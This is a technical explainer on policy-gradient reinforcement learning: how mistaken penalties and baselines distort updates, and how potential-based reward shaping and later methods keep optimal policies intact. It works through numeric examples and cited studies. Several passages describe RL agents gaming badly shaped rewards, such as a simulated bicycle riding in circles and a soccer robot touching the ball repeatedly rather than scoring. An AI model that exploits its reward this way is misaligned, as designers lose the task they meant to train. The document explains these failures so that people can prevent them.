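Now suppose the agent subtracts the state value as a baseline. To isolate one decision, suppose also that it has learned the other three decisions and is undecided only at t = 2, where it picks each option with probability 0.5. Without the penalty, the right choice is worth 0.9 and the wrong one 0, so the state value is 0.45 and the advantage of the right choice is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45.

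With the penalty, the right choice is worth −0.1, the state value is −0.05, and the advantage of the right choice is −0.05. The update now slightly favours the wrong choice. With γ = 1, the penalty and the reward would cancel, and the update would favour neither choice.

A critic does not prevent this, because it learns to predict the returns that the agent receives, including the penalties. The figure of −0.05 applies only once the critic has learned this. While the critic still predicts 0.45, the first penalised success produces an estimate of −0.1 − 0.45 = −0.55, which lowers the probability of the right choice much more.

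Most faulty rules are wrong only some of the time. If the penalty falls on the right third choice with probability q, that choice is worth 0.9 − q, which is still better than the wrong one as long as q is below 0.9. At q = 0.3 its advantage is 0.3, so the average update is two-thirds as large as it would be without the penalty. Individual updates vary, though. When the agent makes the right choice, seven updates in ten have a multiplier of +0.6 and three have −0.4.

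The limit of 0.9 depends on what the agent does afterwards. An agent that gets the last decision right only half the time earns 0.45 on average after the right third choice, before any penalty. Any q above 0.45 then makes the right third choice look worse than the wrong one. The same faulty rule therefore does more harm early in training, when the agent does not yet earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

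**An earlier choice can reverse first.** Suppose the agent can also leave the task at t = 1 through a safe exit worth 0.2. Continuing is worth 0.9 times the value of the state at t = 2. The table shows the value of continuing while the agent is still undecided at t = 2 and after it has learned the right choice there.

| Penalty probability q | Value of the right third choice | Its advantage | Going on at t = 1, third decision undecided | Going on at t = 1, third decision learned |
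|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.07 | 0.135 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While the agent is still undecided at the third decision, continuing is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × (0.9 − q). This falls below the exit's value of 0.2 once q passes about 0.46, well before the third decision reverses. The agent then starts to prefer the exit and reaches the later state less often, so it has fewer chances to learn the right choice there.

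The agent can recover when q is between 0.46 and 0.68. Suppose q is 0.6 and the agent begins with even odds at both decisions. If it follows the average update in very small steps, its probability of going on first falls to about 0.44. By then the probability of the right choice at the third decision has reached 0.74, so going on is worth more than the exit and its probability starts to rise. An agent that strongly prefers the exit at the start would take far longer to recover, because it seldom reaches the third decision.

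Above 0.68, continuing is worth less than exiting even after the agent has learned the third decision perfectly. The agent then leaves the task permanently, although the true value of continuing is 0.81. If someone placed this agent in the state at t = 2, it could still learn the right choice there, so a researcher who examined only the penalised decision would find nothing wrong.

Even a penalty that falls equally on every action in a state can have this effect. Suppose the rule subtracts 1 at t = 2 whichever option the agent picks. The right choice is then worth −0.1 and the wrong one −1, so the right choice still has an advantage of 0.45 and the agent learns it as easily as before. But continuing at t = 1 is now worth at most −0.09, while a deliberate mistake there earns 0, so the agent learns to fail early. The digit-guessing program with rewards of −10 and −9 doesn't have this problem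 only because it makes a single decision and cannot avoid the penalty by stopping sooner.

### Where the lost probability goes

With two options, whatever probability the good action loses goes to the bad one. With more options, the division depends on how the policy computes its probabilities. Most policies that choose from a fixed list of actions use the softmax function. It gives each action a number z, called a logit, and sets π(a) = exp(zₐ) / Σ exp(z_b), where the sum runs over all actions. If the agent samples action a and the update has multiplier M (the return minus any baseline), the logits change as follows:

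- for the sampled action: zₐ ← zₐ + αM(1 − π(a))
- for every other action b: z_b ← z_b − αMπ(b)

*Small steps no more* analyses this update with the raw reward as M. When M is negative, the logit of every other action rises in proportion to that action's current probability, regardless of how good the action is.

In one example, an agent chooses a good action with probability 0.1 and two bad actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1. It tries the good action and receives a wrong penalty, with αM = −1.

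| Action | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, penalised | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.02 |
| Bad, most likely | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.92 |
| Bad, unlikely | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.06 |

The most likely bad action gains all the probability that the other actions lose. The other bad action's logit also rises, but its probability falls by almost half because the most likely action's logit rises much more. A correct reward of the same size would have raised the good action's probability from 0.1 to 0.35.

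*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a squeeze effect in language models, where the actions are tokens. Penalising a token other than the most likely one sends most of the lost probability to the most likely token. Penalising the most likely token itself can flatten the distribution. The mechanism is the same whether or not the penalty is deserved. A deserved penalty on an unlikely bad action also raises the probability of the most likely action, which does no harm if that action is good.

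A wrong penalty is especially harmful when it falls on a good action that is still unlikely. An agent that is still exploring often finds its best action while that action is improbable, and the penalty then moves probability back to the action the agent already favored and needed to abandon.

Peng and colleagues also looked for the effect while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. They tracked the average log-probabilities of the first-ranked token, the lower-ranked tokens and the sampled token. With GRPO, sampled tokens increasingly coincided with the first-ranked one. Training only on correct responses strengthened this trend, while training only on incorrect responses slowed it but did not stop it, as expected from the squeeze effect. This evidence is indirect because the averages combine penalties on first-ranked tokens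 with penalties on the rest. The paper's remedy is to strengthen a penalty only when it falls on the first-ranked token, and to spread part of each positive update over several likely tokens.

### Why the signs of single updates matter

A baseline can determine which action the agent ends up with, even though it leaves the average update unchanged. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed this by comparing baselines that produce equal noise. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at some value b*, so b* + ½ and b* − ½ give the same variance. Variance therefore can't explain any difference in learning between the two.

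They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. For a softmax policy on a bandit, this amounts to dividing the update by the probability of the sampled action:

zₐ ← zₐ + α (r − b) / π(a)

The first bandit had three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The best action started with a probability of 0.6%, and the worst with 88%. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended at the best action. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the action worth 0.7, as did some with b*, the baseline with the least noise.

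The sign of r − b explains this. A low baseline makes r − b positive for most actions, so most actions, including mediocre ones, become more likely after the agent tries them. The agent then tries them more often and reinforces them again, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. With a high baseline, r − b is mostly negative, so most actions become less likely after the agent tries them. This slows learning but keeps the agent trying other actions.

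Chung and colleagues measured how often a policy commits to the worse action in a bandit with two actions, worth 1 and 0. They used a baseline of −1, which gives both actions a positive multiplier, and ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy ended at the worse action in 5% of trials with the smallest step size, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest.

All the rewards in these experiments were correct, and a negative multiplier for a good action often did no harm because the higher baseline discouraged bad actions even more. A wrong penalty, by contrast, makes the multiplier negative for the good action alone.

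Chung and colleagues recommend a "gap baseline", set between the best reward and the second-best. In their three-action bandit, every update then makes the best action more likely, whichever action the agent samples, and the agent finds the best action with probability 1. If a rule sometimes subtracts 1 from the best action's reward, that action earns 0 instead of 1 in those updates, and no baseline can give it a positive multiplier while giving the action worth 0.7 a negative one.

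Dividing by the probability also makes a single wrong penalty much more serious for a rare action. Suppose the good action has a probability of 0.01, the step size is 0.025 and r − b is −1. The plain update lowers the action's logit by about 0.025, which reduces its odds by roughly 2.5%. The natural gradient update lowers the logit by 2.5, which divides the odds by about 12. A correct reward of the same size would multiply the odds by about 12, so the update is still correct on average. But after the penalty, the agent tries the action only about a twelfth as often, so it may take a long time to receive the reward that would correct the mistake. The agent recovers sooner from a mistaken reward for a bad action, because it keeps trying that action and learns its true value.

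Chung and colleagues address this delay with their other remedy, which draws the agent's actions from a separate distribution that keeps every action reasonably likely and reweights the updates to allow for the difference. They proved that the natural policy gradient then converges to the best action with any bounded baseline, as long as the smallest sampling probability shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of updates. The agent therefore keeps trying a wrongly penalised action, but this cannot help if the penalties have lowered the action's mean reward below that of the alternatives.

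The proofs cover bandits only, but a test on a grid with four rooms gave similar results. The agent started in one room, the two neighbouring rooms held goals with rewards of 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room held a goal with a reward of 1. Over 50 runs per baseline, policies trained with lower baselines became nearly deterministic sooner and tended to earn less reward. With the baseline at b* − 1, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines earned more reward but had not fully converged to the best policy.

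**When an agent stops trying other actions.** Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, worked out when unlucky sampling can leave an agent stuck on one action forever. Suppose the agent keeps sampling one action, and let εₜ be the total probability of all the others at update t. The chance that it never tries any of them again is the product of (1 − εₜ) over all remaining updates. If εₜ shrinks like 1/t, this product is 0, and the agent will eventually try something else. If εₜ shrinks fast enough, for example like 1/t², the product is positive, and the agent may repeat the same action forever.

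The plain softmax update is slow enough to be safe, because its factor 1 − π(a) approaches 0 as the action becomes dominant. The natural policy gradient without a baseline makes εₜ shrink exponentially, and Mei and colleagues proved that it has a positive probability of locking onto any action, including the worst. They also proved that any algorithm that learns only from its own samples, with no outside information about which action is best, either converges no faster than 1/t or sometimes fails. Their analysis assumes positive rewards that the agent observes without noise, so it doesn't cover wrong penalties, but it shows that a good action can disappear even when all the feedback is correct.

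*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the true state value makes the natural policy gradient converge to the best action with probability 1, given a suitable step size. As one action becomes dominant, the state value approaches that action's reward, so r − b goes to 0. Sampling the action again then adds less and less to its logit, and the probability of the other actions shrinks no faster than 1/t. Reduced variance can't explain the convergence, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline.

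Noisy rewards make the guarantee harder to obtain. The paper notes that when a good action earns less than the state value by chance, the update makes the policy worse. To ensure progress on average, the proof uses a step size that shrinks as the sampled action becomes rarer or its mean reward gets closer to the state value. Computing this step size requires the true mean reward, which an agent does not know in practice.

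In one simulation in the paper, the policy stayed near the second-best of a bandit's 20 actions for about 8 million updates before it moved to the best one. The best action had a mean reward of about 0.97 and the runner-up about 0.95, and the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the runner-up. The best action's reward was either −2.03 or 3.97, with equal probability. The policy eventually moved to the best action because the negative rewards were noise around a correct mean. If a faulty rule had also subtracted 1 from that action's reward 3% of the time, its mean would have fallen to about 0.94, below the runner-up's, and the runner-up would have been the correct action to learn.

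## Reward shaping: early failures and the potential-based remedy

In the Pong and four-decision examples, a faulty rule added penalties to a correct task reward. Researchers call such additions reward shaping, and they usually make them to speed up learning. The term comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught a rat to push a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it, because the rat might take a very long time to do so by chance. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task has the same difficulty.

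Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, describe the use of shaping in robot learning in the 1990s. Mataric (1994) treated shaping as the design of a more complex reward function. Dorigo and Colombetti (1997) translated an expert's instructions into rewards for a real robot as it worked. These rewards were added to the robot's other rewards, with no guarantee that it would still learn the intended task.

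### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It received rewards on the half of each circle that approached the goal and no penalty on the other half.

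*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last one. The step into the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives −1, without discounting. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for every step forward between the four positions. Each of these steps now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so a step forward and back gives a net reward of 1. An agent that goes back and forth forever collects unlimited reward, while one that goes straight to the goal collects 106.

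Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot with a similar fault. Its natural reward is for scoring goals, and the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The rewards for touching the ball then add up to more than the reward for scoring. If a goal earns 1 and a touch earns 0.1, for example, eleven touches earn more than a goal, so the robot does best by touching the ball repeatedly. The slides also attribute circling in a bicycle task to a reward for balancing, but Randløv and Alstrøm's own account attributes it to the reward for progress.

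Discounting limits these totals but does not solve the problem. Harutyunyan and colleagues' 2015 paper reproduces the bicycle's loop on a 20 by 20 grid, with the goal in the opposite corner, γ = 0.99 and an extra reward of 1 for every move right or down. Going straight to the goal earns a total of less than 35, including the reward of 1 for reaching it, while alternating right and left forever earns about 50. Over 100 training episodes, the agent given these extra rewards got worse at reaching the goal.

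### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward. In their remedy, the designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), which they call its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

By the theorem, a policy is optimal with these extra rewards if and only if it is optimal without them. The γ in the formula must be the task's discount factor.

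The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)].

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next, so only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has a potential of 0, the first term disappears. It also disappears if the episode never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent's actions then have no influence on the sum, which is −Φ(s₀). The same calculation works from any later step, so for every policy

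Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the action value with the extra rewards. Shaping subtracts the same number from every action in a state and leaves their order unchanged, which proves the theorem. Klassen points out that because the identity holds for every policy, a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

In policy gradient methods, potential-based shaping replaces the return Gₜ from step t with Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), which is equivalent to subtracting Φ as a baseline. This changes the noise in the update but not its expected value.

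In Klassen's example, giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 fixes the problem. A step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts 3, so each pair of steps forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping.

An ideal potential would be the best achievable value of each state. In the four-decision task with γ = 0.9, these values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If they are used as potentials, each right choice earns a combined reward of 0, including the last one, where the task's +1 offsets the loss of 1 in potential. A wrong choice immediately loses the value of the agent's current state, so the agent could learn every decision from its next reward alone. A designer who knew these values would already know how to solve the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate.

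### What the necessity claim covers

Ng and colleagues also claim that the potential-based form is necessary, but they write in their abstract that any other addition may lead to a suboptimal policy "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process, the formal name for the task). The claim therefore applies to a designer who knows nothing about how actions lead from state to state or about the task's own rewards.

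Extra rewards that lack the potential-based form can make an agent choose a worse course of action. Suppose the discounted total of the extra rewards from a state s onward is the same however the agent continues, and call this total −Φ(s). It equals the first extra reward plus γ times the total from the next state, so −Φ(s) = F(s,s′) − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to the potential-based form F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If F does not have this form, two ways of continuing from some state must earn different totals of extra reward. Suppose they differ by 1. In a task where the continuation with the smaller total is better by 0.5 under the original rewards, the extra rewards make the agent choose the worse one.

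The claim still allows an extra reward of another form to preserve the best policy in some tasks. In the four-decision task, a plain penalty of 0.5 on the right third choice leaves that choice worth 0.4 to an agent that gets the last decision right, while the wrong choice is worth 0, so the best policy is unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of changes to a reward function that preserve optimal policies.

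The theorem also applies only to rewards that designers add to the task's own reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses that the guarantee does not extend to a learned reward model that replaces the task reward, as in much training of language models on human preferences. Such a model would need its own proof of equivalence.

### What a loop can earn

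An agent moving in a loop usually receives a nonzero shaping reward on single steps, even when the discounted rewards sum to zero over the loop. Suppose state A has a potential of 0, state B has a potential of 1 and γ is 0.9. Moving from A to B earns 0.9, and moving back loses 1. The discounted sum is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.

Even a whole loop need not sum to zero. A loop of n steps that starts and ends at s has a discounted sum of γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s), or −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s). Starting from B, the two-step loop above sums to −0.19. If Φ(s) is negative, the sum is positive. Wiewiora (2003) writes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that no cycle yields a net benefit from shaping. This is true without discounting or when potentials are at least 0, but not in general.

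The profit is harmless because the agent could have had it anyway. Suppose an agent waits in a state with a potential of −10, again with γ = 0.9. Each step of waiting earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and leaving for a final state with a potential of 0 earns 10. Waiting forever earns a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the same as leaving immediately or after any number of steps. The theorem fixes the discounted sum over the whole future, but the sum over a particular loop can be positive, negative or zero.

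### A wrong penalty that is repaid

Suppose a designer wrongly gives a potential of −1 to the state that follows the correct third choice in the four-decision task, and 0 to all other states. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 0.9 when it enters this state. When it leaves, it gains 0 − (−1) = 1, whether its last choice is correct or not. The two extra rewards, discounted back to the third decision, sum to −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.

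The table compares this with a plain penalty of 0.9 on the right third choice. In both episodes the first three choices are right.

| Decision t | Success, potential-based | Success, plain penalty | Wrong last choice, potential-based | Wrong last choice, plain penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | −0.729 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

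With the potential-based penalty, the first three returns are the same as they would be without any penalty. At the last decision, both returns are higher by 1, so the right choice is still better by 1. No later reward offsets the plain penalty, so it cancels the credit for three right choices in a successful episode and makes those choices less likely after a failure at the last step.

The potential-based penalty can still do temporary harm. Without a baseline, a wrong last choice now has a return of +1, so it becomes more likely whenever the agent makes it. Over many episodes, the right choice becomes more likely overall because its return is 2, but the updates are noisier.

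An agent that relies on a critic faces a delay while the critic learns. Suppose the agent uses generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0, so that only the next reward and the critic's predictions count, and the critic initially predicts 0 everywhere. The first update after the right third choice then has a multiplier of −0.9, because the critic does not yet predict the later reward that offsets the penalty. The right choice looks better than the wrong one only once the critic's prediction for the penalised state exceeds 1. If the agent makes the last decision at random, the correct prediction is 1.5, and a critic that closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each visit needs about 11 visits to pass 1. The agent recovers as long as it keeps trying the right choice during that time.

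### Initial values

Wiewiora showed that bad initial value estimates cause the same delay. He compared two agents that use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values and updates it after every step. One agent receives potential-based rewards, while the other goes without them but starts with Φ(s) added to the value of every action in state s. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts at every step.

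The proof works by induction. At each step, the first agent's error contains the extra reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second agent's error contains the same two terms because its estimates for s′ and s include the potentials. The errors are therefore equal, so both agents change their estimates by the same amount. If the agents choose actions based only on the differences between action values in a state, as most do, they also choose their next action with the same probabilities.

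Wiewiora proved this for Q-learning and stated that it extends to other temporal-difference methods. The same algebra applies to the critic in a policy gradient method. If V′ is the prediction of a critic trained with the extra rewards, its one-step error equals the ordinary error for V = V′ + Φ. A wrongly negative potential at a state therefore has the same effect as initializing the critic with too low a value for that state.

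This explains why a poor potential can slow learning even though the best policy stays the same. Wiewiora cites results on tasks where an agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the initial values are too low, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high, the time grows only polynomially in deterministic environments, because the agent keeps trying actions until it has corrected the overestimates.

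### Scores that change during training

A designer may want to correct a potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, with the extra reward

γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. When the agent leaves a state, the program must use the score that the state had when the agent entered it. The terms then cancel as before.

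In the example where the agent gets its penalty back, the designer might notice the mistake while the agent is in the penalised state and change that state's potential from −1 to 0. The agent has already lost 0.9. If the program uses the new potential to calculate the shaping reward for the next step, the agent receives 0 and never recovers the loss. If it uses the old potential, the agent receives 1, and later visits to the state carry no penalty.

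This condition is easy to break in modern software. Many algorithms store past steps and reuse them for learning much later, when the potential may have changed several times. Bahrpeyma lists this stored data and the rescaling of rewards during training among the points where common practice differs from the theory.

### The end of an episode

The proof requires the term γᵀΦ(s_T) to disappear. In an episode that ends, this happens only if the final state has a potential of 0, as Grześ (2017) emphasised for tasks of finite length. Suppose a designer mistakenly gives a potential of −2 to the final state that follows four right choices. The last right choice then receives a reward of 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, while a wrong one receives 0. Because the agent never leaves a final state, no later reward offsets the penalty, and the agent learns to make the wrong choice.

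Giving all final states the same nonzero potential is not safe either. With γ below 1, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on the length of the episode, so a positive potential favours short episodes and a negative one favours long ones. Without discounting, a shared potential adds only a constant, provided every episode eventually ends. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) suggests setting the final state's potential to zero. In a task with a fixed number of steps, this applies to whatever state the agent is in when time runs out.

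### Scores for actions

Many hand-written rules concern actions, such as "don't move the paddle at full speed". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore allowed potentials for pairs of states and actions:

F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum still telescopes, but what remains is −Φ(s,a), which differs between actions. The shaped action value is now Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a), and an agent that picks the action with the highest shaped value may pick the wrong one. It must add Φ(s,a) back before comparing.

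If the agent compares shaped values without adding the potential back, good advice can make it prefer the worse action. Suppose the better of two actions is worth 0.5 and the other 0, and the designer recommends the better one by giving it a potential of 1. Its shaped value is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is lower than the other action's 0. Adding the potential back restores the correct order.

A policy gradient agent that uses observed returns has no table of values to correct, but it can add Φ(sₜ,aₜ) to the multiplier of each update. This restores the original return exactly, so the advice has no effect. Without the correction, the potential acts as an action-dependent baseline and makes the expected update wrong.

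### Turning any advice into a potential

Potentials are also awkward to write. Harutyunyan and colleagues' 2015 paper gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second and there is no discounting, taking it twice in a row earns an extra reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for the first step, so the encouragement disappears. The expert would rather specify the extra reward directly.

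The paper's method does this by learning the potential. Let R†(s,a) be the reward that the expert would like to give. Besides its ordinary action values, the agent learns a second table Φ, trained on the negative of the advice:

Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + β[−R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)]

where β is a step size. The extra reward is the difference between successive potentials, γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), with each Φ taken at the time of its visit. Once Φ has converged, Φ(s,a) equals −R†(s,a) plus γ times the average of Φ(s′,a′), so the extra reward is on average equal to R†(s,a). The second table must learn faster than the ordinary one for this to work.

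The paper claimed that the method also preserves the best policy. According to its derivation, the shaped values differ from the true ones by the initial potential Φ₀(s,a), so starting the table at zero would make correction unnecessary. On the grid with the looping agent, an agent using the method avoided the loop and learned faster than one without advice.

The two properties cannot both hold for arbitrary advice. If the extra reward equals R† on average at every step, the agent is in effect maximising the task reward plus R†, and that sum can have a different best policy from the task reward alone. In 2020, Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found that the 2015 derivation is valid only for the first state and action of the run. The extra rewards from step t onward sum to −Φₜ(s,a), where Φₜ is the potential at step t. As the second table is updated, Φₜ moves away from zero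 and the shaped values change with it.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid, where reaching the goal earned 1 and γ was 0.3. A deliberately bad expert gave +1 for moves away from the goal. Averaged over 50 runs, the 2015 method did not converge to the best policy, even when the agent explored more at the start. This fits a rough calculation that treats the advice as ordinary reward, in which an agent next to the goal can earn 1 by entering it, or about 1.10 by stepping away and back forever. The original experiments had used only helpful advice, so they could not reveal the flaw.

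The obvious correction is to add the current Φₜ(s,a) to the shaped values before choosing an action. With this change, the agent found the best policy despite a bad expert, but with a good expert it learned more slowly than an agent without advice. Positive advice makes Φ negative, and Φ becomes more negative as training updates the table. The value added back is then more negative than the potentials used in earlier rewards, so the correction discourages the actions the expert recommended.

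**Policy-invariant explicit shaping.** Behboudian and colleagues' own proposal, which they abbreviate to PIES, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its ordinary values from the task reward and keeps the advice in the separate table Φ. When it chooses an action, it maximises

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. The minus sign turns the negated advice back into encouragement. Once ξ is 0, the advice no longer affects the agent's choices, and it can converge to the best policy like any other agent. In the tests it did so with the bad expert and learned faster with the good one.

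The guarantee depends on enough training after the advice ends, and on enough exploration to try actions the advice discouraged. The designer also has to choose C. On the two-by-two grid, the best value was 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one, so choosing a good value beforehand requires some idea of how good the advice is.

### Correcting the reward with two critics

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, wanted to keep the extra rewards throughout training. They focused mainly on exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Some earlier methods made such bonuses safe by subtracting them all at the end of the episode. Because of discounting, the deduction needed to cancel a bonus grows by a factor of 1/γ with each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a bonus from the first step of a 1,000-step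 episode requires a deduction about 23,000 times as large.

Forbes and colleagues' method, called ADOPS, uses one critic for the task reward and another for the extra reward. Write Q_E and V_E for the action value and state value under the task reward, V_I for the state value under the extra reward, and F for the extra reward itself. The method calculates

Ω = V_E(s) − Q_E(s,a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′) − F

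which is the adjustment that would make the action exactly as good as the policy's average when both kinds of reward count. It then applies one of two rules:

- If the action is worse than average under the task reward, the method lowers the extra reward until the action is also slightly worse than average in total.
- If the action is at least average under the task reward, the method raises the extra reward until the action is at least average in total.

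If the extra reward agrees with the task reward in this sense, the method leaves it unchanged. The long-run total of the remaining extra rewards can be higher for one action than for another, which is impossible with a potential of states. Forbes and colleagues prove that every non-trivial environment has harmless extra rewards of this kind that potential-based methods cannot express.

When the agent is undecided only at the third step, the wrong penalty of 1 on the right choice there lowers that choice's value to −0.1 and the average to −0.05. The method corrects this by adding 0.05 to the right choice, which brings it up to the average, and subtracting slightly more than 0.05 from the wrong choice. The right choice is then ahead again, but only by the small margin the method uses to break ties. The agent no longer learns the wrong decision, though it may learn the right one very slowly.

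The proof assumes exact values and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state. Real critics are least accurate early in training, particularly when the task reward is rare, which is also when designers most want to add rewards. If a critic wrongly assigns an action a low value, the method will lower the extra reward for that action too.

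Forbes and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent rarely earns any points without an exploration bonus. A version of PIES adapted for it did well at first, but its score fell as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and did not recover. All three versions of the new method finished significantly above it, with 20 runs per version. The paper reports a significant advantage over the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038) for only one of them, which started with the full bonus and phased in the correction during training. The experiment used bonuses, so it does not show how well the method handles wrong penalties.

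## What shaping rewards do to learning in practice

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to keep the best policy the same, but the guarantee does not cover how long an agent takes to find that policy or how it behaves during training. The guarantee concerns the discounted sum of the extra rewards over a whole episode, but PPO learns from single rewards and from sums that generalized advantage estimation cuts short. PPO implementations often also rescale the rewards by a factor that changes during training.

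Suppose a designer wrongly gives a potential of −1 to a corridor that the agent must cross and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.99. The agent loses 0.99 when it enters, earns 0.01 for each step inside, and gains 1 when it leaves 20 steps later. Discounted back to the entrance, these rewards sum to 0. With λ = 0.95 and a critic that predicts 0 everywhere, the later rewards count for less and the sum is −0.59. As in the four-decision task, the update discourages the agent from entering until the critic learns to predict the later gain.

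### A running robot

Early tests of potential-based shaping mostly used grids and other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a simulated humanoid robot that learned to run with PPO. All runs had the same basic rewards for following speed commands and moving smoothly. Some runs added direct rewards at every step for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical joints. Others used these three terms as potentials, so the robot gained reward when its posture improved and lost reward when it worsened.

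Over ten runs of each kind, the potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally. Their main benefit was more consistent results, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 for the basic rewards alone. Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its normal value. Results with the potential-based rewards changed little, while high weights on the direct rewards made the robot sacrifice performance on its actual task. The direct reward for an upright torso was especially harmful, because a running robot has to lean and sway.

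Jeon and colleagues found that learning was unstable with the discount factor inside the shaping formula, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 elsewhere. This gives up the guarantee, but the departure from exact shaping is small. The difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the exact shaping reward plus a direct reward of 0.01 × Φ(s′).

### Why good steps can earn negative rewards

The discount factor can cause trouble because it affects the sign of the shaping reward. Suppose a path to the goal has 200 steps and the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1, or by 0.005 per step. With γ = 0.99, a correct step from a state with potential Φ earns

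0.99 × (Φ + 0.005) − Φ = 0.00495 − 0.01Φ.

This is negative whenever Φ is above 0.495, so every correct step in the second half of the path receives a penalty. A step back receives an even lower reward, which is why the best policy doesn't change.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) give the general condition in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. When potentials are positive, a step that raises the potential by δ earns a negative reward if δ is below (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. They write that such errors are more likely at low potentials, but their inequality implies they are more likely at high ones, as in the example.

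Subtracting 1 from every potential on the path makes the reward for every correct step positive. It also makes the reward for a step back positive in the first half of the path, where the potential is now below −0.495. In general, adding a constant c to the potential of every non-final state changes the reward for an ordinary step by −(1 − γ)c. The reward for a step into a final state changes by −c, because the final state's potential has to stay at 0.

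Whether a negative reward discourages the agent depends on the agent's initial value estimates. If all action values start at Q₀, the first trial of an action raises its value only if the reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. The same condition determines the sign of an actor-critic method's first one-step error if the critic initially predicts the same value for every state. Müller and Kudenko therefore choose a shift that cancels both the initial value and the task's usual reward per step.

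In a test on a 25 by 25 grid, Q-learning did not converge within 100,000 steps when the initial values were −1 or 1, even with the ideal potential, but it worked well with initial values of 0.01. A further grid test used initial values of −1, 0 and 1 and gave a reward only at the goal. The agent found the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the initial value.

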